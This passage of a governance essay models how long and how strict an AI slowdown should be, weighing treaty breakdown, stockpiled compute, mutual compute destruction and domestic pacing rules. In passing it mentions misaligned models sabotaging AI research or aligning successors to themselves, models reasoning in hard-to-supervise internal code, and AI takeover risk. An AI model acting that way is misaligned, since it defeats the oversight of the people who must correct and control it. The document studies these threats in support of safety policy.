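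If the agreement collapsed after three years, researchers would also have less to show for the time under Plan S than under Plan A, because they would have had much less help from increasingly capable AI.

The authors favour Plan S if the deal is likely to last and if building more capable AI early would do little for safety or be too dangerous. They favour Plan A if the deal is fragile and more capable AI would be safe and useful. One author says that if the risk of collapse were very low, the plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better. Even then, this author would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects. The reference calculation, which has no enforcement hazard, gives an optimum of 30 years, at the bottom of that range.

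### The chance of a breakdown

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly rate of breakdown, b, is constant, the agreement's chance of surviving ten years is e^(−10b). Setting that equal to 52% gives a b of about 6.5% a year.

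The 6.5% figure covers more than formal collapse. One author estimates that about half the risk in the first five years comes from deals that survive in name but lose much of their effectiveness. Such a deal might still slow AI somewhat, so treating all 6.5% as a return to racing is pessimistic. But the figure leaves out secret projects. A Plan A author separately estimates a chance of about 20% over ten years that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force a response, which is another 2.2% a year.

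The breakdown rate is probably not constant either. The five-year estimate is 35–40%, with wide error bars. Combined with the ten-year estimate of 48%, it implies a rate of about 9% a year for the first five years and under 4% a year for the next five. A deal that survived its early years would then be fairly likely to continue.

All these numbers are judgments about a kind of treaty that nobody has tried. They also apply only if governments make the deal, and individual authors put the chance of that at 3–15%. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy depends on. This is a serious criticism of Plan A's feasibility, but it matters less for how long a deal should last once governments have made one.

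### Compute as dry tinder

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the plan's steady growth in computing power could make a breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous. The deal is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can do AI research rapidly build better versions of themselves. It pauses that process just before it begins, in about 2030, while companies keep building data centres.

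By Davidson's figures, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that began after a breakdown in 2033 would therefore run 25 times faster than one in 2030, and one that began after a breakdown in 2040 would run about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

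Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Researchers may still look for better methods under Plan A, but they must publish them, and the countries in the deal decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion.

Davidson thinks this would make a breakdown more likely as well as more dangerous. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, every government would have reason to fear that another was about to try, and to move first. The two rivals in Gan's model face a similar problem, with response times measured in months. Plan A would also bring China close to the US in computing power and algorithms, so China would be better placed to win a race that followed. Davidson thinks a Chinese win would probably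 lead to a global dictatorship, though he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

*Plan A by AI 2040* disputes that speed is a major cause of the danger. It argues that what people know about alignment when the explosion starts may matter more, and that they would know more after several years of the deal. People and AI systems would also have some influence over the explosion's speed, so it would not automatically run as fast as possible. In the reference calculation, ten years of safety research cut launch risk by 63%. A breakdown in year ten would therefore be safer than launching today unless the stockpiled compute multiplied the risk by more than 2.7.

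### Mutual destruction of compute

The authors knew of the problem, and one accepts that the extra chips could easily make a failed deal worse than no slowdown. They propose "mutually assured compute destruction" as a solution. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

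If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them. Both would keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal. In principle, this would return them to roughly their old positions, without the stockpile. The threat of destruction is also supposed to discourage cheating, since a country that broke the deal would lose the chips it needed to benefit from cheating.

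Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons. First, other countries might not detect a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion takes days, a cheating country could finish it, or copy out the trained models and algorithms, before losing the data centres. Second, the cheating country might defend the data centres, having secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent in troops. Third, the data centres would be harder to place if more countries took part. If some of Europe's were within reach of the US and others within reach of China, neither could destroy all of Europe's computing power alone, and the US would have to trust China to do its share.

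The third doubt, which worries Davidson most, is whether governments would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would then lose its own. If China caught the US cheating, it could either attack and lose its data centres or keep them and join the race. Attacking would also weaken its position relative to the US, because once both sides' data centres were gone, the chips in cold storage would leave China with about a tenth of America's computing power instead of about half.

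Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because a country with intact chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild them. Plan A therefore requires the factories and robots to be where the other side can destroy them too. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Lobbying persuaded the US government to relax its limits on Nvidia's chip exports, and Davidson expects far more resistance to this arrangement.

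A government that hesitated for even a few days might be too late, so Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This fix for k would make the threat more believable, but it could become a new source of ε, because a false alarm could then destroy much of an economy or start a war before anyone had checked it.

### Adding a breakdown to the model

Suppose the deal breaks down at a yearly rate b, and a breakdown leads at once to a launch with k times the current risk. Here k applies only to a breakdown, because governments that keep the deal until its planned end can restart as slowly as they like. If T is the planned length, the chance of a good outcome is

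V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ b e^(−(λ+b)t) (1 − k p(t)) dt + e^(−(λ+b)T) (1 − p(T)).

The integral adds up the chances of a safe launch after a breakdown at each date t before the planned end. The second term is for a deal that lasts the full T years. Differentiating gives

dV/dT = e^(−(λ+b)T) [ b(1 − k p(T)) + r p(T) − (λ + b)(1 − p(T)) ],

and after cancelling terms the bracket becomes

(r + λ − b(k − 1)) p(T) − λ.

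The best launch risk and planned length are therefore

p* = λ / (r + λ − b(k − 1))

T* = (1/r) ln[ p0 (r + λ − b(k − 1)) / λ ].

If k is 1, b disappears from both formulas. A breakdown then forces a launch at the current risk, just as if governments had chosen to end the deal that day. Planning for another year does no extra harm if the deal fails during that year, and still brings the benefit of research if it holds. A deal that is more likely to break down is therefore worth less, but its best planned length is the same.

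The table uses a b of 6.5% and the other values of the reference calculation.

| Risk multiplier after a breakdown (k) | Best planned length | Launch risk at the planned end | Chance that the deal lasts that long | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breakdowns (b = 0) | 30 years | 1.0% | 100% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 30 years | 1.0% | 14% | 90.8% |
| 1.5 | 26 years | 1.5% | 18% | 86.9% |
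| 2 | 20 years | 2.8% | 28% | 83.1% |
| 2.4 | 7 years | 10.0% | 64% | 80.3% |
| 2.5 or more | none | 20.0% | n/a | 80.0% |

A deal planned for 30 years would last only about 13 years on average, but 30 years is still the best length to plan for when k is 1. When k is 2, the best planned length falls to 20 years.

The effect is mild compared with that of a yearly hazard. An ε of 2.4% ruled out any slowdown, but a 6.5% yearly chance of a breakdown that doubles launch risk still allows a slowdown of 20 years, because safety research reduces the harm a breakdown can do. At the start, when launch risk is 20%, doubling it adds 20 percentage points, so the expected loss is 1.3 points a year. After 20 years, the expected loss is less than 0.2 points a year.

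If b(k − 1) is greater than r, every extra year of planned waiting raises the overall risk, even if nothing else threatens humanity. When b is 6.5% and r is 10%, this happens once k exceeds about 2.5. If r is 2%, a k of about 1.25 is enough to rule out a deal.

The best length depends on b and k only through b(k − 1), so halving the breakdown rate, b, has the same effect as halving the extra danger, k − 1. If an impaired deal were harmless and only a complete collapse restarted the race, b would be about 3.3%, and with k = 2 the best plan would last 26 years instead of 20. Adding the author's 2.2% a year for secret projects shortens the best plan. If those projects also doubled launch risk, it would last ten years.

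The best planned length also depends on when breakdowns occur. If they follow the two estimates above, at about 9% a year for five years and just under 4% a year after that, the best length with a k of 2 rises from 20 years to 25, because whether to continue depends only on the breakdown rate near the end.

### How large k could be

The earlier formula k = m^(ζ−1) converts Davidson's speed-ups (m) into values of k. If ζ is 1.1, a 25-fold speed-up gives a k of 1.4 and a 600-fold speed-up gives 1.9. If ζ is 1.2, the same speed-ups give 1.9 and 3.6.

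When k grows during the deal, the condition for waiting another year uses its current value. If b is 6.5%, a ζ of 1.1 would support all ten years of Plan A. If ζ is 1.2 instead, governments should end the deal after about four years, when computing power would make an explosion more than 80 times faster. No existing measurement of ζ can distinguish 1.1 from 1.2, so the reference calculation can't determine whether the stockpile is acceptable.

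The level of danger today also limits k, because launch risk can't exceed 100%. Davidson similarly argues that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't make matters much worse. But if the risk is 10% and computing limits would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could raise that risk greatly. With a launch risk of 10%, k could be as high as 10, far more than the 2.4 that would rule out a deal. With a launch risk above about 40%, even certain catastrophe after a breakdown would not make a short deal worse than none. Stockpiled compute should therefore most worry people who think AI is only moderately dangerous.

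### What the time is used for

A Plan A author has given rough probabilities of a great future under three policies. A ten-year Plan A that goes as written gets 95%. A ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, with no exception for safety research, gets 50%, and no slowdown gets 20%. By these estimates, the slowdown that only caps computing power adds 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and following Plan A instead adds another 45.

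If anything short of a great future counts as a failed launch, and the background hazard is ignored, launch risk falls over the ten years from 80% to 50% under the crude cap (an r of about 5% a year) and to 5% under Plan A (about 28% a year). The author attributes the difference to help from more capable AI, research on the kinds of system that will eventually matter, and the freedom to use safer but less efficient methods.

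The 95% figure applies only if the deal holds. With a breakdown rate of 6.5% a year and a k of 1, it falls to about 83%, and the 50% for the crude cap to about 43%, both still far above 20%.

Plan A can thus be seen as accepting a higher k in exchange for a higher r. Suppose both plans have the same breakdown rate, but a full stop has an r of 5% and leaves k at 1, while Plan A has a k of 2. In the reference calculation, with each plan at its best length, Plan A would need an r of about 16% to match the full stop. The author's estimates imply that Plan A's r would be well above that. Critics who think current AI contributes little to the hardest parts of alignment would expect it to be lower than 16%.

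### Freezing or dismantling the hardware

Davidson's alternative would reverse Plan A by banning new chips and factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave less computing power to fuel an intelligence explosion, but it has two large drawbacks. Algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Having less computing power might also force developers to rely on smaller models that reason in an internal code instead of readable text, which makes them harder to supervise. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start with software, because governments could add chips later if that went badly, while persuading them to destroy chips they already had would be much harder.

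A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement went further, proposing that the US, China and their allies destroy many of their existing AI chips, along with the chip factories and the equipment in them. The reader estimated that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the deal.

The reference calculation strongly favours such a delay. Suppose any restart, planned or not, takes 15 years, and safety research continues throughout. Even with a 6.5% yearly breakdown rate, the chance of a good outcome is 95.6%, close to the 96.1% for a deal that never fails. If the lack of advanced AI halved the rate of safety progress to 5%, the chance of a good outcome would still be about 92%, higher than for any fragile deal in the table.

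One of the plan's authors replied that this version of Plan S might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. After a decade or more of quiet work on algorithms, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips might be enough to reach superintelligence first in a world that had dismantled its data centres, though it would give little advantage in a world full of them. The reader thought that spies would probably find such a project and that chips wear out after about five years. If the reader is wrong, a breakdown could come without the 15 years' warning that makes the proposal attractive. Destroying an industry that large would also cause a much bigger initial shock than pausing it.

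## How strict a slowdown should be: four proposals for US companies

Governments could also stop only part of frontier development. Strictness, s, is the share they stop, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a full halt), and the reference calculation has so far used s = 1. A looser rule might meet less resistance and so be less dangerous to enforce, but it would improve safety less.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four rules that the US government could impose on its own companies without waiting for China. The project would start with the simplest and move to the harder ones as auditors gain experience.

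### What inspectors would have to check

**A full pause.** Companies would stop making their models more capable, including models they use only internally. They could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. Inspectors would check that no chips were training or improving a model. Companies could prepare by generating training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models during it. Safety research that needs a lot of computing power would also stop, because inspectors would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities work.

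**Minimum compute shares.** A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check how the company classified its work. They would not have to judge what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish the code and results from that share. If it used the share to improve its models, competitors could copy the research it had paid for.

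This rule has loopholes too. An outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back to the company, or the company could train on its customers' conversations, so the project would forbid both. A company might also keep its best code out of any experiment it had to publish, which could make the safety work less useful. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

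**Older models for AI research.** Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage that research or shape its successor. Auditors would have to inspect each model's work and judge whether it counted as AI research, and companies could exploit any exception for testing or safety work. The project would use either this rule or minimum compute shares, not both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a limit on research computing as equally good or slightly better, but would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

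**A cap on monthly risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. The project considers this the best rule if governments can run it well, because it rewards whatever lowers risk. For example, a company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would have a reason to withdraw the model, and companies might agree to use safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient.

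However, nobody can observe the risk directly. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Such abuse would be harder to prove than a false report of compute use, because compute use is a matter of fact. IFP argues that near-term policy should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, and that objection seems to apply most strongly to the risk cap.

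### From 75% to 40%

The project illustrates the risk cap with an example, from which Gan's scenario takes its 18-month development period and 75% risk at full speed. In the example, assessors judge that the cap could reduce the 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, that works out to roughly 1% per company per month. The project offers these numbers only as an example and calls the threshold enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

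A cap of 1% a month per company is consistent with a total risk of 40% only if the dangerous period is short. Three companies at the cap reach a combined risk of 40% after 17 months. If the cap stretched development to 30 months and every company stayed at its limit, the risk would be 59%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses a slightly higher cap, about 1.6% a month per company, and calculates that over 30 months it guarantees only that the total risk stays below 77%, which is no better than the risk at full speed. The actual risk would be lower, because companies would be well under the cap in the early months. A limit on total risk, instead of monthly risk, would avoid this problem.

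### Fixing the delay or fixing the risk

Gan compares these rules in a model where nobody knows how well safety research works. Under a rule on compute shares, the speed of development depends only on how much computing power goes to capability research. The government therefore knows the delay in advance, but not how much safer AI will be after it. Under a risk cap, a company has to slow down until its risk is below the limit, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if the US stopped.

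The table gives Gan's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In the first two columns of results, Gan assumes that this probability is 75% at full speed, and each rule that slows development delays it by at most 12 months. The last column, from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that starts six months behind and never slows down.

| Rule for the leading country | No rival | No rival, safety research a quarter as productive | Rival keeps racing |
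|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 20% | 54% | 29% |
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 60% | 41% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no slowdown | 46% | 68% | 57% |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 87% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 65% | over 99% | 97% |

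With no rival, a pause lowers the risk by 55 percentage points if the freed computing power goes to safety research, but by only 12 if it all goes to customers. Gan starts each pause at its best date, which is month 1.5 for the first and month 10 for the second. The AI Futures Project's stopgap is closer to the second.

The risk cap does badly because of how Gan's simulated company complies with it. The company develops at full speed until it reaches the cap and then advances slowly, spending many months with very capable systems at the highest risk allowed. It could meet the same cap by putting all its computing power into safety research for a year and then developing AI at the original pace, with all spare computing power still going to safety research. That would leave a 2% risk, though customers would get no service for 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive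 as expected, no strategy can meet both the cap and a 12-month limit on delay.

### When a rival keeps racing

When the model includes a rival, two domestic rules make the world less safe than an unrestricted race. Gan finds that the risk cap raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the rule on older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly at the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The rival nearly catches up at that stage, having done less safety research. The chance that the rival causes the catastrophe rises from 13% in a race to 47% under the cap and 36% under the rule on older models.

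This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, which prefers the risk cap partly because the cap slows development late, when more capable AI could help most with safety. But the project accepts that extra time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy American models.

A stricter rule can also do worse than a looser one. If the leader keeps 5% of its computing power for capability research, the global risk is 41%. Cutting that share to 0.85%, the smallest that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes, raises the risk to 67%, almost all of which comes from the rival.

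These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the best 12-month pause still leaves a 94% risk, compared with 99% for a race. They also assume that the rival never responds to the leader's restraint. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down as well, and that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies less to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the rival picks up the leader's methods would allow a 15-month pause instead of a 12-month one and reduce the global risk from 29% to 18%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US can slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI, a more lasting advantage than a few months' lead in research.

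### Adding strictness to the reference calculation

Suppose safety progress is proportional to strictness, s, so that launch risk falls at a rate of rs, where r is the rate under a full halt, 10% a year. Strictness here is the fraction by which development slows, not the fraction of computing power companies lose. In Gan's scenario, minimum compute shares cut the computing power for capability research by 85% but make that research only about 2.5 times slower, so s is roughly 0.6.

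Suppose also that the yearly enforcement hazard is εs², where ε is its value under a full halt. Squaring s means that mild limits provoke little resistance and each further tightening provokes more than the last. The chance of a good outcome is then

V(T, s) = e^(−(λ + εs²)T) (1 − p0 e^(−rsT)).

To find the best strictness, let X = sT. This is the amount of safety progress, measured in years of full halt. A slowdown with an s of 0.5 needs 20 years to achieve what a full halt achieves in ten. Replacing T with X/s gives

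V = e^(−(λ/s + εs)X) (1 − p0 e^(−rX)).

For any given amount of safety progress, s now appears only in the first exponent. The best s is therefore the one that minimises

(λ + εs²)/s = λ/s + εs,

which is the total yearly hazard per unit of safety progress. A very loose slowdown takes so long that the background hazard builds up, while a very strict one is too dangerous to enforce. Setting the derivative, −λ/s² + ε, to zero gives

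s* = √(λ/ε),

or a full halt if ε is no larger than λ. At this strictness the enforcement hazard, εs², is exactly equal to the background hazard. The hazard per unit of progress is then 2√(λε), and putting that in place of λ in the baseline formula gives the best X.

| Yearly hazard at a full halt (ε) | Best strictness | Best length | Chance of a good outcome | Best full halt, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
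| 0.1% | 1 | 23 years | 93.6% | 23 years, 93.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.45 | 34 years | 89.3% | 12.6 years, 87.5% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 38 years | 87.1% | 7 years, 83.4% |
| 2% | 0.22 | 40 years | 84.8% | 1.4 years, 80.2% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 34 years | 81.9% | none, 80.0% |

When ε is 1%, the best policy is to stop about a third of frontier development for 38 years, rather than all of it for seven years. A yearly hazard of 2.4% was enough to rule out any full halt. But if governments can loosen the rules, some slowdown is worthwhile until ε reaches about 16%.

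Neither p0 nor r appears in the formula for s*. So in this model, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or how fast safety research works, should still agree on how strict an open-ended slowdown should be, and disagree only about how long it should last.

This result holds only if the enforcement hazard rises faster than strictness. If the two rose in proportion, a full halt would be best, because it would finish the safety research soonest without adding enforcement hazard per unit of progress. As long as the hazard rises faster, the exact curve makes little difference. With ε at 1%, the best s is 0.34 if the hazard grows with s to the power 1.5, and 0.37 if it grows with the cube. Diminishing returns to safety research would favour looser rules. If progress grew with the square root of s, the best s would be 0.18.

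A more doubtful assumption is that nobody launches superintelligence for 38 years while two thirds of frontier development continues. If a slowdown can hold for only ten years, the best strictness at the same hazard rises to 0.61. If it can hold for less than about 1.8 years, a full halt is best, because gentle rules would have too little time to achieve anything. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules could gain about a year at most.

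### How the form of the danger changes the best strictness

A one-time shock and a raised resumption risk can depend on strictness in the same way. Suppose the shock is qs², with a q of 5%, so that

V = (1 − qs²) e^(−λT) (1 − p0 e^(−rsT)).

The best slowdown then has an s of about 0.63 and lasts about 40 years. It is stricter than the best slowdown under the yearly hazard, because governments run the risk only once, however long the slowdown lasts. Loosening the rules still helps, because the benefit of a smaller shock outweighs the extra years of background hazard. If q is below about 1.5%, a full halt is best.

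For resumption risk, suppose the slowdown multiplies launch risk by k = 1 + 0.5s². A full halt (s = 1) then raises launch risk by 50%, but safety research is also fastest under a full halt. Over several decades that research removes the added risk along with the rest, so the best policy is a full halt for 34 years.

| Danger at full strictness | Best strictness and length | Chance of a good outcome | Best strictness if limited to one year | Best strictness if limited to ten years |
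|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard of 1% | 0.32 for 38 years | 87.1% | 1 | 0.61 |
| One-time shock of 5% | 0.63 for 40 years | 92.7% | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Launch risk multiplied by 1.5 | 1 for 34 years | 95.7% | 0.10 | 1 |

The one-year column almost reverses the order. A yearly hazard has little time to do harm in a single year, so governments can be strict. A shock would do as much harm after one year as after thirty, but the slowdown would have brought only a year's safety progress. A riskier restart would do more harm after one year than after thirty, because safety research would have had little time to reduce the added risk. A full halt would add about nine percentage points of launch risk after one year, but only about half a point after thirty. If the danger takes either of these last two forms, a short slowdown should be mild. With a 5% shock, a one-year full halt is worse than no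 slowdown (77.7%, against 80%), while a one-year slowdown with an s of 0.24 is very slightly better than none, at 80.2%.

Squaring s also has a large effect here. Even if imposing a full halt were certain to destroy everything of value, the best policy under the formula would be a 73-year slowdown with an s of 0.19, with an estimated 85% chance of a good outcome. This result depends entirely on the guess that a rule one fifth as strict is only one twenty-fifth as dangerous to impose.

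### If a full halt is easier to enforce

There are good reasons to doubt that guess. Some of the danger comes from resistance, which probably grows with strictness. But some comes from uncertainty about whether others are cheating, and a complete halt may leave less of that uncertainty than a partial one. An inspector can tell from a data centre's power use whether it is running, but it is much harder to tell whether it spends 15% or 25% of its time on forbidden research.

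The AI Futures Project calls a full pause relatively simple to enforce. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule less extreme than shutting off the chips needs audited accounts of how companies use their computing power. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, says it is arguably harder to check that training stays within agreed limits than to check that there is none. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that even the ratio of training to customer use may not give inspectors enough information.

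*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed plan for a percentage limit, and carrying it out would take a lot of work. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

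If that means 6% of all computing power, the hidden computing power matters more as the limit gets tighter. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, a company that hid 6% would do research about 18% faster than if it had complied with a 15% limit, and almost 50% faster than if it had complied with a 5% limit. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

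Auditors would also have to agree on what to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but they reject it because companies could then not use the rest of their computing power for safety research.

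If confusion about cheating is the main danger, a moderately strict slowdown is the worst option. Governments would constantly dispute what counts as forbidden research, any of these disputes could become a crisis, and they would get only part of the safety progress. They would do better with a full halt, where any training is a violation, or with a rule so mild that nobody gains much by breaking it. The advice to stop a third of development for decades would become advice to stop all of it for a shorter time.

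A full halt can carry a higher yearly hazard than a partial one and still be the better choice, because it allows about three times as much safety progress each year as a slowdown with an s of 0.32. In the reference calculation, a full halt is the better choice if its enforcement hazard is below about 0.53% a year, roughly half the 1% assumed above.

A halt has its own enforcement problems. A hidden stock of chips is worth more when everyone else's are switched off. Lifland warns that merely delaying training runs would let unused software build up, which would raise k. Switching off data centres would also anger customers and investors, which might increase the initial shock.

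The best level of strictness may change as inspection improves. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools to check their activity are not ready. Once the tools are ready, the data centres could start serving customers again. That supports the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a full pause and move to more flexible rules when auditors can enforce them.

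## The same enforcement risk entered three ways

The danger of enforcing a slowdown can justify making it longer or shorter, and stricter or looser, depending on when the danger arrives. The table compares the forms of this danger in the reference calculation. The strictness column assumes the danger grows with the square of s, except in the last row, which is based on the comparison of Plan A with a full stop.

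| Form | What it assumes | Effect on best length | Effect on best strictness | Events it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time shock (q) | The danger comes with imposing the slowdown | None, unless the shock rules out any slowdown | Looser, and very mild if the slowdown must be short | A strike on a state that refuses to join; a crisis during the first search for chips |
| Constant yearly hazard (ε) | Every year in force is equally dangerous | Shorter | Looser, but a full halt if the slowdown can last only a year or so | Accusations of cheating; a slow slide into tyranny |
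| Rising yearly hazard | Danger starts near zero and builds up | Shorter, with heavy losses from staying too long | Full halt | Shrinking warning time as rivals add chips |
| Fixed addition to launch risk | Some danger at the restart that safety research can't remove | Slightly longer | Much the same as for a shock | A secret project that ignores safety methods and launches first |
| Fixed multiplier of launch risk (k) | A riskier restart that safety research can still improve | A few years longer | Full halt if it can last decades, very mild if it can't | Development moving to less careful companies or the military |
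| Growing multiplier | The restart gets riskier with every year of waiting | Longer, then zero once the growth nearly cancels safety progress | Full halt if the growth is slow, looser if it is fast | Stockpiled chips and unused algorithms |
| Breakdown (b and k) | The deal may collapse into a riskier race | Shorter if k is above 1, otherwise unchanged | Looser only if better AI speeds up safety research a good deal | A treaty that lapses or that a major power leaves |

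When the enforcement hazard rises steadily from zero, loosening the rules leaves its total unchanged and adds years of background hazard. Halving s cuts each year's enforcement danger to a quarter, but the slowdown then takes twice as long to achieve the same safety progress, and over twice the time a steadily rising hazard accumulates to four times the total. For the growing multiplier, a full halt is best as long as the growth cancels no more than half of yearly safety progress. If it cancels 8 of the 10 percentage points, an s of about 0.6 gives the fastest net progress.

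### One risk, three best lengths

Suppose the enforcement hazard totals about 6%. If it all comes as a one-time shock, the best pause in the reference calculation still lasts 30 years. If it is a fixed addition to launch risk, the best pause lasts about 31 years. If it is spread out at 0.5% a year, the best pause lasts 12.6 years, and the hazard over that time adds up to the same 6%.

| Length of pause | Shock of 6% | Addition of 6 points to launch risk | 0.5% a year |
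|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76.9% | 75.8% | 81.4% |
| 5 years | 82.2% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| 12.6 years | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| 19 years | 89.5% | 89.3% | 86.6% |
| 30 years | 90.3% | 90.3% | 82.7% |

At 12.6 years the three forms give almost the same chance of a good outcome, so analysts can use whichever is most convenient to compare a pause of that length with launching today, which has an 80% chance. The form matters when they are choosing the length, because extending the pause adds enforcement risk under a yearly hazard but not under a shock.

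Wrongly expecting a shock does more harm than wrongly expecting a yearly danger. Governments that plan a 30-year slowdown because they expect a shock lose 4.8 percentage points if the danger is really yearly. Those that stop after 12.6 years because they expect a yearly danger lose 2.7 points if it is really a shock. A government that can't tell which form it faces could choose about 19 years, which comes within one point of the best result under all three forms.

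A total risk is also meaningless without the length of the pause it covers. If a forecaster says that enforcing a 30-year pause carries a 6% total risk, the yearly risk is about 0.2%, not 0.5%, and the best pause is about 19 years.

### How dangerous AI is today

An added hazard of 0.5% a year shortens the best pause by 17 years, whatever the launch risk. Today's launch risk, p0, appears in the formula for the best length both with and without the hazard, and subtracting one length from the other cancels it. If the best pause without the hazard is shorter than 17 years, adding the hazard makes it best not to pause at all.

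| Launch risk today (p0) | Best length with no enforcement hazard | Best length with 0.5% a year | Yearly hazard that rules out any pause | Shock that rules out any pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | none | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 23 years | 6 years | 1.0% | 7% |
| 20% | 30 years | 12.6 years | 2.4% | 17% |
| 50% | 39 years | 22 years | 9.9% | 47% |
| 75% | 43 years | 26 years | 29.9% | 74% |

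At a launch risk of 75%, launching at once becomes the better choice only if the total yearly hazard, including the background, reaches 30%. Hardly anyone expects enforcement to be that dangerous, so people who accept the AI Futures Project's 75% have little reason to argue about whether to pause. At a launch risk of 5%, a hazard of even half a percent a year is enough to make launching at once the better choice.

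Both ends of that range have supporters. Gan, who uses the 75% figure, notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so none is exactly p0. Still, a researcher near those survey medians could reject a long pause if they thought enforcement added 0.5% risk a year, while someone who shared that view of enforcement but put p0 at 75% would want a 25-year pause.

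### How fast safety research works

The years lost to an enforcement hazard depend much more on the rate of safety progress. Gan's fitted estimate is 8.6% a month, or an r of about 103% a year, when a company spends its usual 5% of computing power on safety. The table compares this rate with two slower ones, all at a launch risk of 75%.

| Rate of safety progress (r) | Best length with no enforcement hazard | Best length with 0.5% a year | Chance of a good outcome without and with the hazard |
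|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 138 years | 59 years | 83% and 54% |
| 10% a year | 43 years | 26 years | 95% and 81% |
| 103% a year | 6.4 years | 4.7 years | 99% and 97% |

At Gan's rate, the hazard shortens the best pause by less than two years, because the research is nearly finished before much danger has built up. If the rate is only 2%, the same hazard shortens the best pause by almost 80 years and lowers the chance of a good outcome by 29 percentage points. Disagreement about enforcement therefore matters most to people who are pessimistic about safety research.

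Gan's rate is for an 18-month period. The 4.7-year figure comes from extending that rate to about three times that length, by which time progress may have slowed, so it is not a forecast.

### Counting the same danger twice

A covert project is the easiest danger to count twice. It looks like a yearly hazard because it might provoke a war during the pause, and like a raised resumption risk because it might launch an unsafe system before anyone else. Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects inside member countries as one way their treaty could fail, but they don't separate these outcomes.

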